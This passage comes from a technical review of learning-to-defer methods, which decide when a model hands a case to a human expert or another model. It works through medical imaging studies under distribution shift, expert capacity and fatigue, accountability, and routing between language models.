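2. Divide the remaining data by purpose. Train the model on one part, calibrate its probabilities on another and set the deferral threshold on a third. Keep a fourth part untouched to measure the original deferral loss. Measuring that loss on the data used to set the threshold would make it look too low and the OOD gap too large.
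3. Freeze the model, the calibration and the threshold.
4. Run the frozen system on the untouched original cases and on the held-out ones.
5. Collect the model's answer and the expert's answer on every test case, whether or not the rule deferred it, and get the correct answer from an independent source such as a biopsy. Experts should work under the conditions they will have when the model defers to them.
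6. Report the deferral loss on both datasets, the OOD gap with its parts for mix, expert and model, and the deferral rate. Next to these, give the error of the model alone, of the expert alone, and of a system that defers the same number of cases at random.

One practical reason to freeze the threshold is that hospitals can rarely recalibrate a model from another institution (*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends freezing the threshold only after validation on external data, with results broken down by group. A hospital that adjusts its threshold during that validation needs data from yet another site for the final test.

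Testing a deferral rule at one new site is not enough to show that it will work at others. If a rule passed at two randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at more than three quarters of similar hospitals, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it passed at 19, the upper limit on the share of hospitals where it could fail would be about 15%. Adding patients from the same two hospitals would make the results there more precise but would not lower the limit for similar hospitals.

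### A frozen rule on a second dataset

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, followed most of these steps. They trained five networks on TN5000, a collection of 5,000 thyroid images. If the networks' predictions for an image differ too much, a radiologist reviews it. Otherwise the system recommends a biopsy when the average probability of cancer is high, suggests no biopsy when it is low, and sends everything in between to the radiologist. They set the thresholds so that at least 95% of biopsy recommendations would be for malignant nodules, then applied them unchanged to 614 images from another collection, TN3K.

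Cancer was less common in the new images, at 38% instead of 71%. The middle column of the table shows the effect this drop alone would have had if the system had treated malignant and benign images as before.

| | TN5000 | TN5000 rates with TN3K's mix | TN3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31% | 44% | 63% |
| Biopsy recommendations for malignant nodules | 95% | 83% | 62% |

The change in mix explains less than half of either shift. The rest comes from the system treating the same kinds of nodule differently. From TN5000 to TN3K, the share of benign nodules it recommended for biopsy rose from 10% to 22%, while the share of malignant ones fell from 80% to 58%. Some of this difference may come from image preparation rather than from the patients, because the two collections mark nodules differently and Sadib and colleagues had to crop the images differently.

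The review rate also varied without any shift, from 23% to 39% across five repetitions on TN5000, each with its own thresholds set on 400 images. A rate of 63% is well outside that range, but a hospital that saw 38% at a new site could not conclude much from it. A stricter policy, which Sadib and colleagues had chosen in advance for the external test, sent 84% of the TN3K images to a radiologist.

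The study can't show whether the system as a whole became less accurate, because no radiologist read the deferred images. The extra reviews might have prevented most of the additional errors or very few of them.

### Joint risk-coverage curves

Coverage is the share of cases the model keeps, so it equals one minus the deferral rate. A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate on kept cases at every coverage. The joint curve that Konuk and colleagues use instead, mentioned earlier, also counts the doctors' errors:

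joint risk at coverage τ = (model's errors on kept cases + doctors' errors on deferred cases) / all cases

The curve shows the deferral loss at each possible threshold τ. The loss equals the model's error alone at τ = 1 and the doctors' error alone at τ = 0. If the uncertainty score is worthless, deferring by it is the same as deferring at random, and the curve is a straight line between those two points. If the score is useful, the curve falls below that line.

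The table gives an invented example. At each hospital, the system defers its most uncertain cases first.

| Deferral rate | Original hospital, joint error | New hospital, joint error | New hospital, error on kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (model alone) | 12.8% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 16.2% | 14.3% |
| 40% | 9.2% | 13.8% | 9.7% |
| 60% | 9.6% | 13.2% | 7.0% |
| 80% | 10.4% | 13.4% | 5.0% |
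| 100% (doctors alone) | 11.2% | 14.0% | – |

The original hospital would set its threshold to defer 40% of cases. Suppose the model is overconfident at the new hospital, so that the same threshold defers only 20% there. The deferral loss is then 16.2%, which is worse than letting the doctors read every case. But a study that reported the lowest loss on the new curve, 13.2%, would conclude that the joint system beats both the doctors and the model. A threshold with that loss exists, but the hospital can't find it without diagnoses from the new site.

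The same problem affects the most relevant evidence from real doctors. Konuk and colleagues used 17,119 ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres, with assessments by 66 doctors. They tested seven types of model on ordinary held-out patients, on two unseen hospitals, and separately on 15 unseen devices. The joint doctor-model systems beat both the doctors and the models in all three settings. On unseen devices, they scored about 4 points higher than either on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, while using 75% less of the doctors' time. On unfamiliar data, the models lost their advantage over doctors, and the joint systems needed more doctor input to do well.

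These results use the best coverage in hindsight. For each type of model, Konuk and colleagues also chose the uncertainty measure that gave the lowest joint risk at any threshold on the test data. The supplement, *Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, reports the area under the joint F1 curve between 50% and 100% coverage, which allows a rough check. For the standard classifier on unseen devices, that area corresponds to an average joint F1 of about 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the classifier alone. On unseen hospitals, the average is about 0.74, compared with 0.72. So a hospital that picked a threshold at random from this range might expect a gain of about 2 points over the model alone, roughly half of what the best threshold gave on unseen devices. On familiar data, the average gain was close to zero.

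The best coverage also varied by method. On familiar data, one method did best when the model kept 60% of cases and another when it kept 95%. A hospital that switched methods but kept the old deferral rate could lose most of the benefit.

Christiansen and colleagues' study comes from the same group and uses the same images, but its rule has no uncertainty threshold to tune. The model and a non-expert examiner both assess each patient, and if they disagree, an expert decides. In a simulation on 2,660 patients, the rule had an F1 score of 82.7%, compared with 77.2% for current practice, in which non-experts refer uncertain or suspicious cases. It reduced referrals from about 52 to 19 per hundred patients.

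However, the newer model scored 83.5% by itself, compared with 83.6% when combined with an expert as first reader and 79.5% for experts alone. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can generalise to unseen centres, but not that handing cases to people improved accuracy. The model outscored both groups of examiners at 17 of the 19 centres. It might have done less well against doctors in a clinic, because the examiners saw only images and no other patient information.

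None of the doctors reviewed patients from their own centre, so they were also working on another hospital's images. This makes the comparison fairer than most, but because the doctors weren't assessed on their own centres' patients as well, there is no way to tell how much accuracy they lost.

### When deferring more makes the remaining cases worse

Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, found that deferring the most uncertain cases can leave a model with harder cases, rather than the easier ones expected. They trained models to detect diabetic eye disease on photographs from the United States and tested them on photographs from India. A standard network's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random diseased eye a higher score than a random healthy one, was 0.94 when it kept every image, 0.91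 when it deferred half, and 0.82 when it deferred 70%. Accuracy on the kept images also fell at high deferral rates, though less sharply. Such failures were largely absent on the American photographs.

Error rose because the models were often very confident when they wrongly detected disease in a healthy eye. They were usually unsure when they missed disease, so those images went to the clinician early. As the rule deferred more uncertain images, the confident false alarms made up a growing share of the images that remained.

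A larger network and two methods designed to estimate uncertainty better all failed in the same way, but two other remedies worked. The first defers the same proportion of the images the model calls healthy as of those it calls diseased, so high confidence in one diagnosis no longer keeps its errors from being deferred. This needs no retraining, and it works as long as images with a higher predicted probability of disease are still more often diseased. The second trains the network to ignore features that distinguish the two countries' photographs, which requires unlabelled images from the new source. Averaged over all deferral rates, AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.96 with the first remedy and 0.98 with the second. Both remedies also helped on chest X-rays, but reweighting the training images to resemble the new ones did not.

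In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) found a more dangerous failure, because the remaining errors were missed disease. A classifier trained on the same Indian collection deferred 73 of 366 images and missed no disease among the rest. On another collection, DDR, it missed 616 of about 844 diseased eyes when it deferred no images. Deferring the fifth of images it was most uncertain about reduced the missed cases by 97, to 519, which is less than the reduction of about 123 expected from deferring a random fifth.

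On the original data, deferring to a specialist and lowering the probability at which the classifier reports disease both eliminated missed cases. The lower threshold produced 67 false alarms, while deferral left about 14 and sent 73 images to a specialist. Which is better depends on the specialist's time and accuracy, so a test should include the lower threshold as a comparison.

This kind of failure can occur without shift. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found that deferral could substantially worsen performance on intensive-care data, even for models that scored well on standard measures. The models assigned too much confidence to wrong predictions and too little to correct ones, especially for rarer conditions.

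### Whether learned deferral rules fail sooner

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) expected learned deferral rules to be more fragile on new data than thresholds on a model's uncertainty, since learned rules may pick up patterns specific to the training data. They compared two learned methods with five uncertainty methods on 101,442 photographs of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. For each method, they measured balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy eyes) on the images not deferred to an expert.

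The learned methods had trouble even on familiar images. Both improved at first as the deferral rate rose, but one began to get worse at about 15% and the other at about 40%. Small changes in the cost of deferral caused large jumps in the deferral rate. Adding blur or noise increased this sensitivity. Under noise, the two-stage method (which trains a deferral network on the outputs of an ensemble) got worse at every deferral rate because it deferred images it would have classified correctly.

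Three uncertainty methods worked as intended on familiar images, and two of them also worked under noise. SWAG, which samples several versions of a network from the path its weights took during training, was the best. But Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, got steadily worse as it deferred more of the familiar images. The choice of uncertainty method therefore mattered as much as the choice between uncertainty and learned deferral.

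None of the seven methods acceptably classified photographs from a device absent from the training data. Their AUROC fell from between 0.80 and 0.85 on familiar images to between 0.41 and 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. The two-stage method recognised 99% of healthy eyes but none of the diseased ones. Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on these images. A good expert could still have made the system accurate, but only by reading most of the images.

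The study involves no expert, which weakens it as evidence against learning to defer. Wundram and Baumgartner trained both learned methods with a fixed penalty for deferring instead of an expert's answers, which reduces them to the reject option.

Scoring only kept cases can also make a sensible rule look bad. The two-stage method mostly deferred diseased eyes, which Wundram and Baumgartner call an unwanted shortcut. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have glaucoma, and a model detects 15 of them and correctly clears 95% of the healthy patients. Its balanced accuracy is 72.5%. If it defers 20 of the patients with glaucoma, including all 15 it would have detected, it misses the remaining 10, and its balanced accuracy on kept cases falls to 47.5%. But if a specialist detects glaucoma in 18 of the 20 deferred patients, the model and specialist together find 18 cases instead of 15.

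### Whether a better score survives covariate shift

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) derive the best score for deciding which cases a model should keep when there is no expert to compare it with. The score is how common a case is among those the model gets right, divided by how common it is among those it gets wrong. They approximate this ratio by measuring how close a new image is to training images the model classified correctly and to those it misclassified, then combine the result with the model's confidence.

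They judged each score by the area under the risk-coverage curve, rescaled so that a perfect ordering of the cases gets 0 and a random one gets 1. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their best score for the CLIP model got 0.19, compared with 0.54 for the model's top probability. When they added distorted photographs to the test, their best score got 0.18. The "energy" score, a common measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs, rose from 0.90, slightly better than random, to 1.59, much worse than random. On product reviews, the new scores were barely better than the top probability, with or without shift.

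The mixture makes these results harder to apply to a new hospital. The top probability improved from 0.54 to 0.33 when the distorted photographs were added, although the average error over all coverages rose from 9% to 15%. The model is probably both less certain and more often wrong on distorted photographs, so even a crude score can separate them from the clean ones. At a hospital where every scan comes from the new machine, there would be no clean scans to separate the others from. The test results should therefore include the new data by itself as well as any mixture.

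### Signs of failure in the curve

A hospital that has plotted its curves on held-out data should look for these signs:

- The error on kept cases rises as the system defers more. This can be chance at very low coverage, where one mistake among 20 kept cases adds 5 points, so the plot needs confidence intervals.
- The joint curve lies on or above the straight line between the model alone and the expert alone. Random deferral would then do at least as well.
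- The lowest point of the joint curve is at one end. Either the model or the expert should then take every case.
- The frozen threshold produces a very different deferral rate. A rise soon shows up as extra work, as it would have done in the thyroid study, but staff may welcome a fall that leaves more errors with an overconfident model.
- A tiny change in the threshold causes a large jump in the deferral rate, as it did for several methods in the glaucoma study.
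- The curves for diseased and healthy patients move in opposite directions. An overall improvement may consist of fewer false alarms while missed disease increases.

The area under the curve can hide all of these, because it averages over deferral rates that the hospital would never use.

### What would settle the disagreement

The conflicting results are easier to reconcile if we separate the order in which a system defers cases from the threshold at which it stops. In Konuk and colleagues' experiments, the order remained useful at new hospitals but the best threshold changed, and new diagnoses could be used to correct it. In the experiments by Srivastava and colleagues and by Mardhani, the order itself was no longer reliable, and no threshold on the same score would have fixed it.

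Variety in the training data may be part of the reason. Christiansen and colleagues trained their successful models on data from many hospitals, while the models that failed on retinal photographs were trained on one collection. But Wundram and Baumgartner describe their training images as so diverse that they contain most natural artefacts, and their models still failed on a new device.

A hospital with no diagnoses from the new site can sometimes get a guarantee instead of a test. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider a guarantee that the model will answer at least a set share of new cases and that at most a set share of its answers will be wrong. Without the first condition, a model could meet the guarantee by answering almost nothing. Their method uses labelled old cases to check the error rate and unlabelled new cases to check the share answered, and it certifies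 a rule only if it can confirm both. Halving the margin by which the rule meets the guarantee roughly quadruples the number of labelled cases needed.

The guarantee assumes covariate shift, and the hospital must know much about the form of that shift. Liu and colleagues prove that if the hospital knows only an upper limit on the density ratio, no amount of data is enough in general. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method certified a rule in 583 when given the exact ratios but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. It never certified a rule that violated the guarantee. It certified no rule for a question-answering system moved from one text collection to another built from news stories. Even a certified rule would have a guarantee only for the model's answers, not the expert's.

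A decisive test would train a deferral rule on real experts' answers, freeze it, and run it at many unseen hospitals where both the experts and the model answer every case. None of these studies did all of this. Konuk and colleagues had the doctors' answers, but their rules used only the model's uncertainty to decide when to defer. Christiansen and colleagues' data could support much of this test, because at least seven experts and six non-experts assessed each of the 2,660 patients. Researchers could use data from 18 centres to learn each examiner's strengths and set the threshold, test the frozen rule on the nineteenth, and repeat this for every centre.

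The test would have to be large to detect a modest benefit. Suppose a joint system has an error rate 2 percentage points lower than the experts alone, and on 12% of patients one is right and the other is wrong. It would take about 1,150 patients to show that the difference is not due to chance. The ovarian dataset is large enough, but a typical centre's share of it is not.

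## Deciding who takes unfamiliar cases

A test on held-out data can show that a deferral rule fails on unfamiliar cases, but the hospital still has to decide how to handle them. Suppose a detector flags every scan that looks unlike the hospital's records. The hospital can send a flagged scan to the radiologist, leave it with the model, get an answer from both and settle any disagreement, or make no automatic decision.

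### What speaks for each option

The radiologist may have experience that the records don't show, and she can notice that a scan is too poor to read and ask for another. But her time is limited, and her competence on unfamiliar scans may be as uncertain as the model's.

Leaving the scan with the model takes seconds and costs almost nothing. A flag shows only that a scan is far from the records, and the model may still do well on scans just outside them. The main drawback is that usually nobody checks the scans left to the model, so its errors on a new kind of scan can continue unnoticed.

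Asking both the radiologist and the model can expose errors, because when they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose each scan needs a yes-or-no answer, the radiologist errs on 30% of flagged scans and the model on 40%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 46% of scans and both be wrong on 12%. If a second radiologist settles the disagreements and errs on 20% of them, that adds 9.2%, for an overall error of 21.2%, and the two radiologists do 146 readings per 100 scans. But if the same odd feature misled both the first radiologist and the model, so that both were wrong on 25% of scans, the overall error would be 29%, barely below the first radiologist's 30%.

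Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that when a model is trained jointly with its deferral rule, its predictions are poor advice on the cases it usually defers.

If a hospital trusts neither the model nor the radiologist with a case, it could make no automatic decision and instead repeat the scan, order a different test or refer the patient to a specialist centre. This suits patients who can safely wait. For a suspected stroke, waiting could be worse than relying on either the model or the radiologist.

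### A rule for when competence is uncertain

Smoothness bounds or a small sample may give the hospital only a range for each error rate. Suppose the expert's error rate on a flagged case is between 10% and 60%, and the model's is between 30% and 50%. The ranges overlap, so either could be better. The table shows how many percentage points higher the error rate would be with each choice than with the better choice, at the ends of the ranges.

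| Expert's error | Model's error | Lost by deferring | Lost by keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0 | 40 |
| 10% | 30% | 0 | 20 |
| 60% | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | 30% | 30 | 0 |

Deferring can raise error by at most 30 points compared with keeping the case, and keeping it can raise error by at most 40 points compared with deferring. The minimax-regret rule favors deferring because its largest possible loss is smaller. With two options, this is the same as choosing the one whose error range has the lower midpoint, here 35% for the expert and 40% for the model.

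A change of more than 10 points in a single limit can reverse the decision. If the expert's error could be as high as 75%, deferring could lose 45 points and the model should keep the case. The model should also keep it if a test shows that its own error is at most 38%, because keeping could then lose only 28 points. Accounting for the expert's time can also change the decision. If asking her is considered as bad as 5 extra errors per hundred cases, the two options tie, and if it is considered any worse, the model should answer.

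A hospital that wanted the lowest worst-case error would leave the case to the model, because the model errs at most 50% of the time and the expert might err 60% of the time. A hospital using minimax regret would defer, because keeping the case could mean passing up a very good expert. With a large batch of similar cases, a hospital could also split them between the two. If it sent four sevenths to the expert, its average error rate would be at most about 17 percentage points higher than if it had sent them all to whichever was better.

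The rule can favor an option because its harm is well known, even when another option may do less harm. Suppose postponing the decision does as much harm as 39 errors per hundred cases. Postponing would then be at most 29 points worse than using the expert, if the expert errs 10% of the time. A hospital using minimax regret would therefore postpone rather than use the expert or the model, even though 39 is worse than the midpoint of the expert's range. A hospital that can narrow the ranges by checking a few dozen cases should do so before relying on the rule.

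### Sending unfamiliar cases to people

Gao and colleagues put a detector in front of an ordinary deferral system. If the detector flags a case as unfamiliar, a person decides. Otherwise, the deferral rule chooses between the person and the algorithm. They argue that the deferral rule needs this protection as much as the algorithm does, because both have to extrapolate.

Pearson's conformal switch bars the model from deciding any flagged case. Gao and colleagues allow that the algorithm may still outperform people on cases close to the training data. After deployment, they collect a small set of new cases and set the detector's boundary to maximize total reward, after a deduction for people's time. The resulting boundary can flag nearly every case or almost none.

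Their first experiment used artificial cases described by two numbers. Both numbers averaged zero in the test data. In the training data, the second number averaged between 1 and 9, and a larger average meant a larger shift between training and test. The simulated people chose between two actions using only the first number. The table shows total rewards (higher is better).

| Size of shift | People alone | Algorithm alone | Ordinary deferral | Deferral with detector |
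|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| 3 | 1,821 | 3,489 | 3,741 | 3,774 |
| 5 | 1,821 | 2,988 | 3,090 | 3,185 |
| 7 | 1,821 | 2,561 | 2,651 | 2,950 |
| 9 | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |

At the largest shift, the detector found cases where people did better than the algorithm, which raised the reward by 12%, although results varied a lot between runs. Even at that shift, the algorithm alone did better overall than people alone, so sending every case to a person would have had the lowest reward in every row.

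The second experiment used two collections of digits, one handwritten (MNIST) and one photographed from street numbers (SVHN). Gao and colleagues assumed that people read both equally well, and drew the simulated people's accuracy at random between 40% and 80% for each run. When the algorithm was trained on street numbers and tested on handwriting, the detector made almost no difference (35,120 against 35,109). When it was trained on handwriting and tested on street numbers, ordinary deferral earned 19,912. The version with the detector sent every image to people, so it earned 43,066, the same as people alone. Judging by these totals, the algorithm read only about 9% of the street numbers correctly, roughly the rate expected from guessing among ten digits, while the people were right on about 66%.

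It is reasonable to assume that people read unfamiliar digits as accurately as familiar ones, but that assumption determines the result. With people fixed at 66% accuracy and the algorithm reduced to guessing, any sensible boundary would send everything to people. A radiologist facing a new disease, however, might lose as much accuracy as the algorithm.

A third experiment used real answers from five crowd workers who had labelled sentences from biomedical journals. Gao and colleagues split the sentences so that the training and test distributions differed, and used 150 cases to tune the detector. With the smallest training set, ordinary deferral scored 327, while people alone and the system with the detector both scored 425, because the tuned system again sent every case to people. The sentences all came from one collection that the workers had already labelled, so the shift was new only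 to the algorithm.

### Deferral under a constraint

A hospital may want a firm limit on how often the model answers unfamiliar cases. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, show how to find the most accurate system that respects such limits. Their out-of-distribution constraint is:

P_out(r(x) = 0) ≤ δ

Here P_out is the probability over unfamiliar cases, and r(x) = 0 means the model answers. With δ = 5%, the model may answer at most one unfamiliar case in 20. The system minimises the deferral loss on the original data, subject to that limit.

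The solution extends the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics about finding the test that detects the most true effects for a given rate of false alarms. Each possible action gets a score for accuracy minus a penalty for using up the constraint, and the system takes the action with the highest score. For the constraint above, the rule is to defer when:

p_expert(x) + k · w(x) > p_model(x)

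Here w(x) is the density ratio again, with the unfamiliar cases as the new data. The multiplier k sets the strength of the constraint. (The paper's list of constraints has the density ratio with the opposite sign, which would limit how many unfamiliar cases go to the expert.)

To build the rule, the hospital estimates the two competences and w(x) from training data. It then raises k from zero until, on separate data, the model answers no more than the permitted share of unfamiliar cases. If several cases tie, the rule may have to defer some of them at random to meet the limit exactly. Charusaie and Samadi allow this randomness because finding the best rule without it can be as hard as the knapsack problem, which has no known fast solution in general.

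Suppose k = 0.1, and estimated competence is 70% for the expert and 85% for the model. On a familiar scan with w = 0.5, the expert's score is 75%, so the model handles the scan. On an unfamiliar scan with w = 3, her score is 100%, so the system defers to her and gives up 15 points of estimated accuracy. The constraint therefore makes sense if the hospital distrusts the model's estimate on unfamiliar scans or has another reason to want a person there, but it is not evidence that the person will do better.

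The hospital also has to say in advance what unfamiliar cases look like. In the simplest version, Charusaie and Samadi use the rarest cases in the original data as stand-ins. If these make up 5% of the data, w is 20 for each of them and zero for the rest, so k = 0.01 adds 20 points to the expert's score on every rare case. Rare old cases may be a poor guide to a disease no one has recorded yet. The paper's experiments test fairness constraints on predictions of reoffending and income, but not the out-of-distribution constraint.

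### Why "should have deferred" is too little to record

Charusaie and Samadi prove that labeling each past case as one the system should or should not have deferred, then training a rule on those labels, discards information the best rule needs. Their proof compares two situations that produce the same labels.

Suppose a hospital marks a scan "defer" only if the radiologist was right and the model wrong, and that nothing in the scans helps predict which ones those are. Suppose also that the model is right on two thirds of scans and the radiologist is right on the third that it gets wrong. She could be right on all the other scans or wrong on all of them, and the hospital would still mark a third of scans "defer".

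If she is always right, the hospital should defer every scan to her, for an error of zero. If she is right on only a third of scans, it should defer none, for an error of one third. Using the wrong rule raises the error to one third in the first situation and two thirds in the second. The paper gives two thirds for both, but in the first situation the model errs on only a third of scans. This does not affect the conclusion. The proof includes similar pairs of situations for other ways of marking cases where she and the model were both right or both wrong.

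The hospital should record separately whether the expert was right and whether the model was right. More records of the current kind would not help, because the two situations produce the same marks.

### When experts run out of time

A shift can make many cases unfamiliar at once. Waymo's driverless cars normally treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses and added to congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, Smart Cities Dive reported. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, and one ambulance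 was delayed by 40 minutes.

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 scans a day and its radiologists can read 150 of them. The detector normally flags 100 as unfamiliar, so the radiologists can also read 50 other scans that the rule defers. After the data distribution shifts, the detector flags 350. If the radiologists read only flagged scans, they leave 200 of those unread and can no longer read the other 50 deferred scans.

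The hospital should first ask where a radiologist's reading prevents the most errors. The table gives invented estimates of how much more accurate the radiologists are than the model.

| Kind of scan | Scans a day | Radiologists' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged: new scanner | 100 | 30 points |
| Flagged: recent surgery | 150 | 10 points |
| Flagged: children | 100 | −5 points |
| Not flagged, but normally deferred | 50 | 20 points |

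If radiologists used their 150 readings on randomly chosen flagged scans, they would prevent about 17 errors a day. If they read the new scanner's images and the 50 unflagged scans instead, they would prevent 40. The model should read the children's scans even if more radiologists were available, so the hospital is short of radiologists only for the 150 scans of patients who have had surgery. Leaving those to the model adds 15 errors a day compared with having enough radiologists. If some errors do more harm than others, the hospital should rank scans by the harm a reading would prevent.

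Falling back on the model is safe only if the model can handle these scans. Leitão and colleagues warn that a jointly trained model may fail when reviewers become unavailable. A hospital that expects surges should keep a model trained on all kinds of scans to handle those its reviewers can't get to.

Letting scans wait works for a short surge. If 200 scans are left over on one day and the number of flagged scans then returns to 100, the radiologists can clear the backlog in four days with their 50 spare readings each day. If the shift lasts, the backlog grows by 200 scans a day, and after five days it amounts to nearly a week's work.

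Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, count this waiting as part of the cost of deferral. Their rule defers a case when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the combined cost of review and the extra delay to later cases. If a wrong answer costs 100 units and deferring costs 10, the system should defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 90%. If a backlog raises the cost of deferring to 40, it should defer only below 60%. In their simplest queue model, which assumes no further arrivals, an extra case adds about nine times as much waiting cost to a queue of 100 as to a queue of 10.

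On medical exam questions, accounting for the queue improved their rule whenever experts fell behind. It gave no advantage when experts could answer every deferred question before the next arrived. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study the same problem on social platforms, which typically send posts for human review using fixed thresholds, so posts are added at the same rate however long the queue becomes.

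Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, which is hard to believe for unfamiliar scans. If an expert can make mistakes, deferring to her is worthwhile only when the expected loss she prevents exceeds the price of consulting her. If the model is right on 55% of scans, a perfect expert would prevent 45 units of expected loss, enough to justify a price of 40. An expert who is right on 75% would prevent only 20, so the scan should stay with the model.

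### How haste and fatigue change the estimate

Radiologists could try to read more scans, but they may then make more errors. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (2024) cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of missed findings by 25%. Suppose the same increase applies to all of a radiologist's errors on flagged scans, so that her error rate rises from 20% to 25%, and the model errs on 30% of those scans.

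| | Read by radiologists | Read by the model | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | 150 scans, 30 errors | 200 scans, 60 errors | 90 |
| Double pace | 300 scans, 75 errors | 50 scans, 15 errors | 90 |

Doubling the pace gains nothing, even though the radiologists are still more accurate than the model (75% versus 70%). They read 150 more scans but make more errors on the first 150. A deferral rule that only compared the two accuracies would not account for how each extra scan affects the radiologists' accuracy on the others.

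Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, include expert fatigue in the rule for deferring cases. In their simulation, an expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls as the number of deferred cases grows, while cases the model answers cause no fatigue. With one of their example curves and a session of 100 cases, accuracy is about 96% after the expert has read 20 cases and 77% after 50. On four image datasets, their system outperformed methods that assumed constant expert accuracy. But the tests simulated the kind of fatigue the system was designed for, and the simulated experts' errors did not depend on how difficult the image was.

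Studies of radiologists' working hours give less clear-cut evidence. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025), senior doctors corrected emergency reports no more often at night than by day. But the night staff had fewer reports to write, about 20 an hour compared with 26, and the hospital enforced rest before and after night shifts. The slower pace may have offset tiredness, so an estimate of radiologists' accuracy from quiet days may be too high for a surge, even if the scans are familiar.

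### Accountability

Pearson's other argument for human review, that somebody should be accountable for unusual decisions, doesn't depend on who is more accurate. If a radiologist errs on 35% of flagged scans and the model on 30%, having her read 100 of them a day instead of the model causes 5 extra errors a day. A hospital could still prefer her because she can explain her reasoning to the patient and face professional consequences for negligence. But it should make that choice knowing about the extra errors, rather than assuming that human review is also safer.

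Sending a case to a person doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Montreuil and colleagues list unclear accountability among the risks of sharing decisions between a model and a person. If a radiologist misreads a newborn's scan that the system sent her because she reads adults' scans well, part of the fault lies with whoever set the rule for assigning cases. She also needs the time and information to make a real decision, and she may not have them if she is reading at twice her usual pace.

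An organisation can also take responsibility for automatic decisions without having a person make each one. After the power cut, Waymo apologised at a public hearing and answered questions from city officials. A hospital could name a doctor to be responsible for the model's decisions on flagged scans and to check a sample of them regularly.

If the hospital does require human review, Charusaie and Samadi's constraint shows how much the requirement lowers accuracy on the original data. Letting the model answer one more percentage point of unfamiliar cases would raise that accuracy by about k percentage points. The constraint also has to fit the experts' capacity. If 350 scans are flagged in a day and radiologists can read only 150 of them, the model would have to answer at least 57% of the flagged scans that day. To have a person review every one, the hospital must find more radiologists or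 let patients wait.

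## Routing unfamiliar queries between AI models

A company with access to several language models can use a router, a program that sends each query to the model most likely to answer it well. A router is a deferral rule whose experts are all models. It usually learns how competent each model is from benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. If all the benchmark questions are about science and programming, the router has to extrapolate when a customer asks about a tenancy agreement.

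Models are much easier to test than radiologists. The company can have every candidate answer the same thousand questions overnight, including those the router would have sent elsewhere, to measure misallocation loss directly. Xue, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *R2-Router* that adding a new model to their router costs less than $50 in usage fees and takes about 30 minutes of training on one graphics card. Fatigue also doesn't affect a model with fixed weights. But somebody still has to score the answers, and the company has to repeat the measurement when a vendor updates a model or customers start asking different questions.

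### Deferring when the small model is unsure

An older arrangement, the cascade, runs the smallest model first to save computing time on easy queries. If that model's confidence (usually the probability it gives its top answer) passes a threshold, the cascade returns the answer. Otherwise it calls a larger model.

Jitkrittum and colleagues showed in 2023 that sending a query to the larger model when the small model's confidence is low works as well as the best rule if that confidence ranks queries in the same order as the small model's advantage over the larger one. This holds, for example, when the larger model is equally reliable on every query. But the condition applies to the small model's true probability of being right, which its stated confidence only estimates. When the data shift, that estimate can fail even if the larger model is reliable on every query.

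Suppose a cascade uses a small model's answer when that model is confident, which is on 60% of queries, and sends the other 40% to a large model. On familiar queries, both models are right on 95% of those the small model keeps, and the large model is right on 80% of those it is sent. The cascade is then right on 89% of queries, the same as the large model alone. On a new kind of query, the small model is still confident 60% of the time, but it is right on only 75% of the queries it keeps, where the large model would be right on 90%. If the large model is right on 75% of the queries it is sent, the cascade's accuracy is 75%, compared with 84% for the large model alone. The cascade still sends 40% of queries to the large model, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show up in the company's bill.

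Jitkrittum and colleagues proposed training a separate predictor of how much better the large model would do on each query. In their tests with specialist models, noisy labels and shifted data, this worked significantly better than relying on the small model's confidence. But the predictor also learns from examples, so it may fail on queries unlike them.

### How routers estimate competence

A cascade can use the small model's answer to decide whether to call a larger model. Most routers choose a model before any has answered, so they depend entirely on estimates from past queries.

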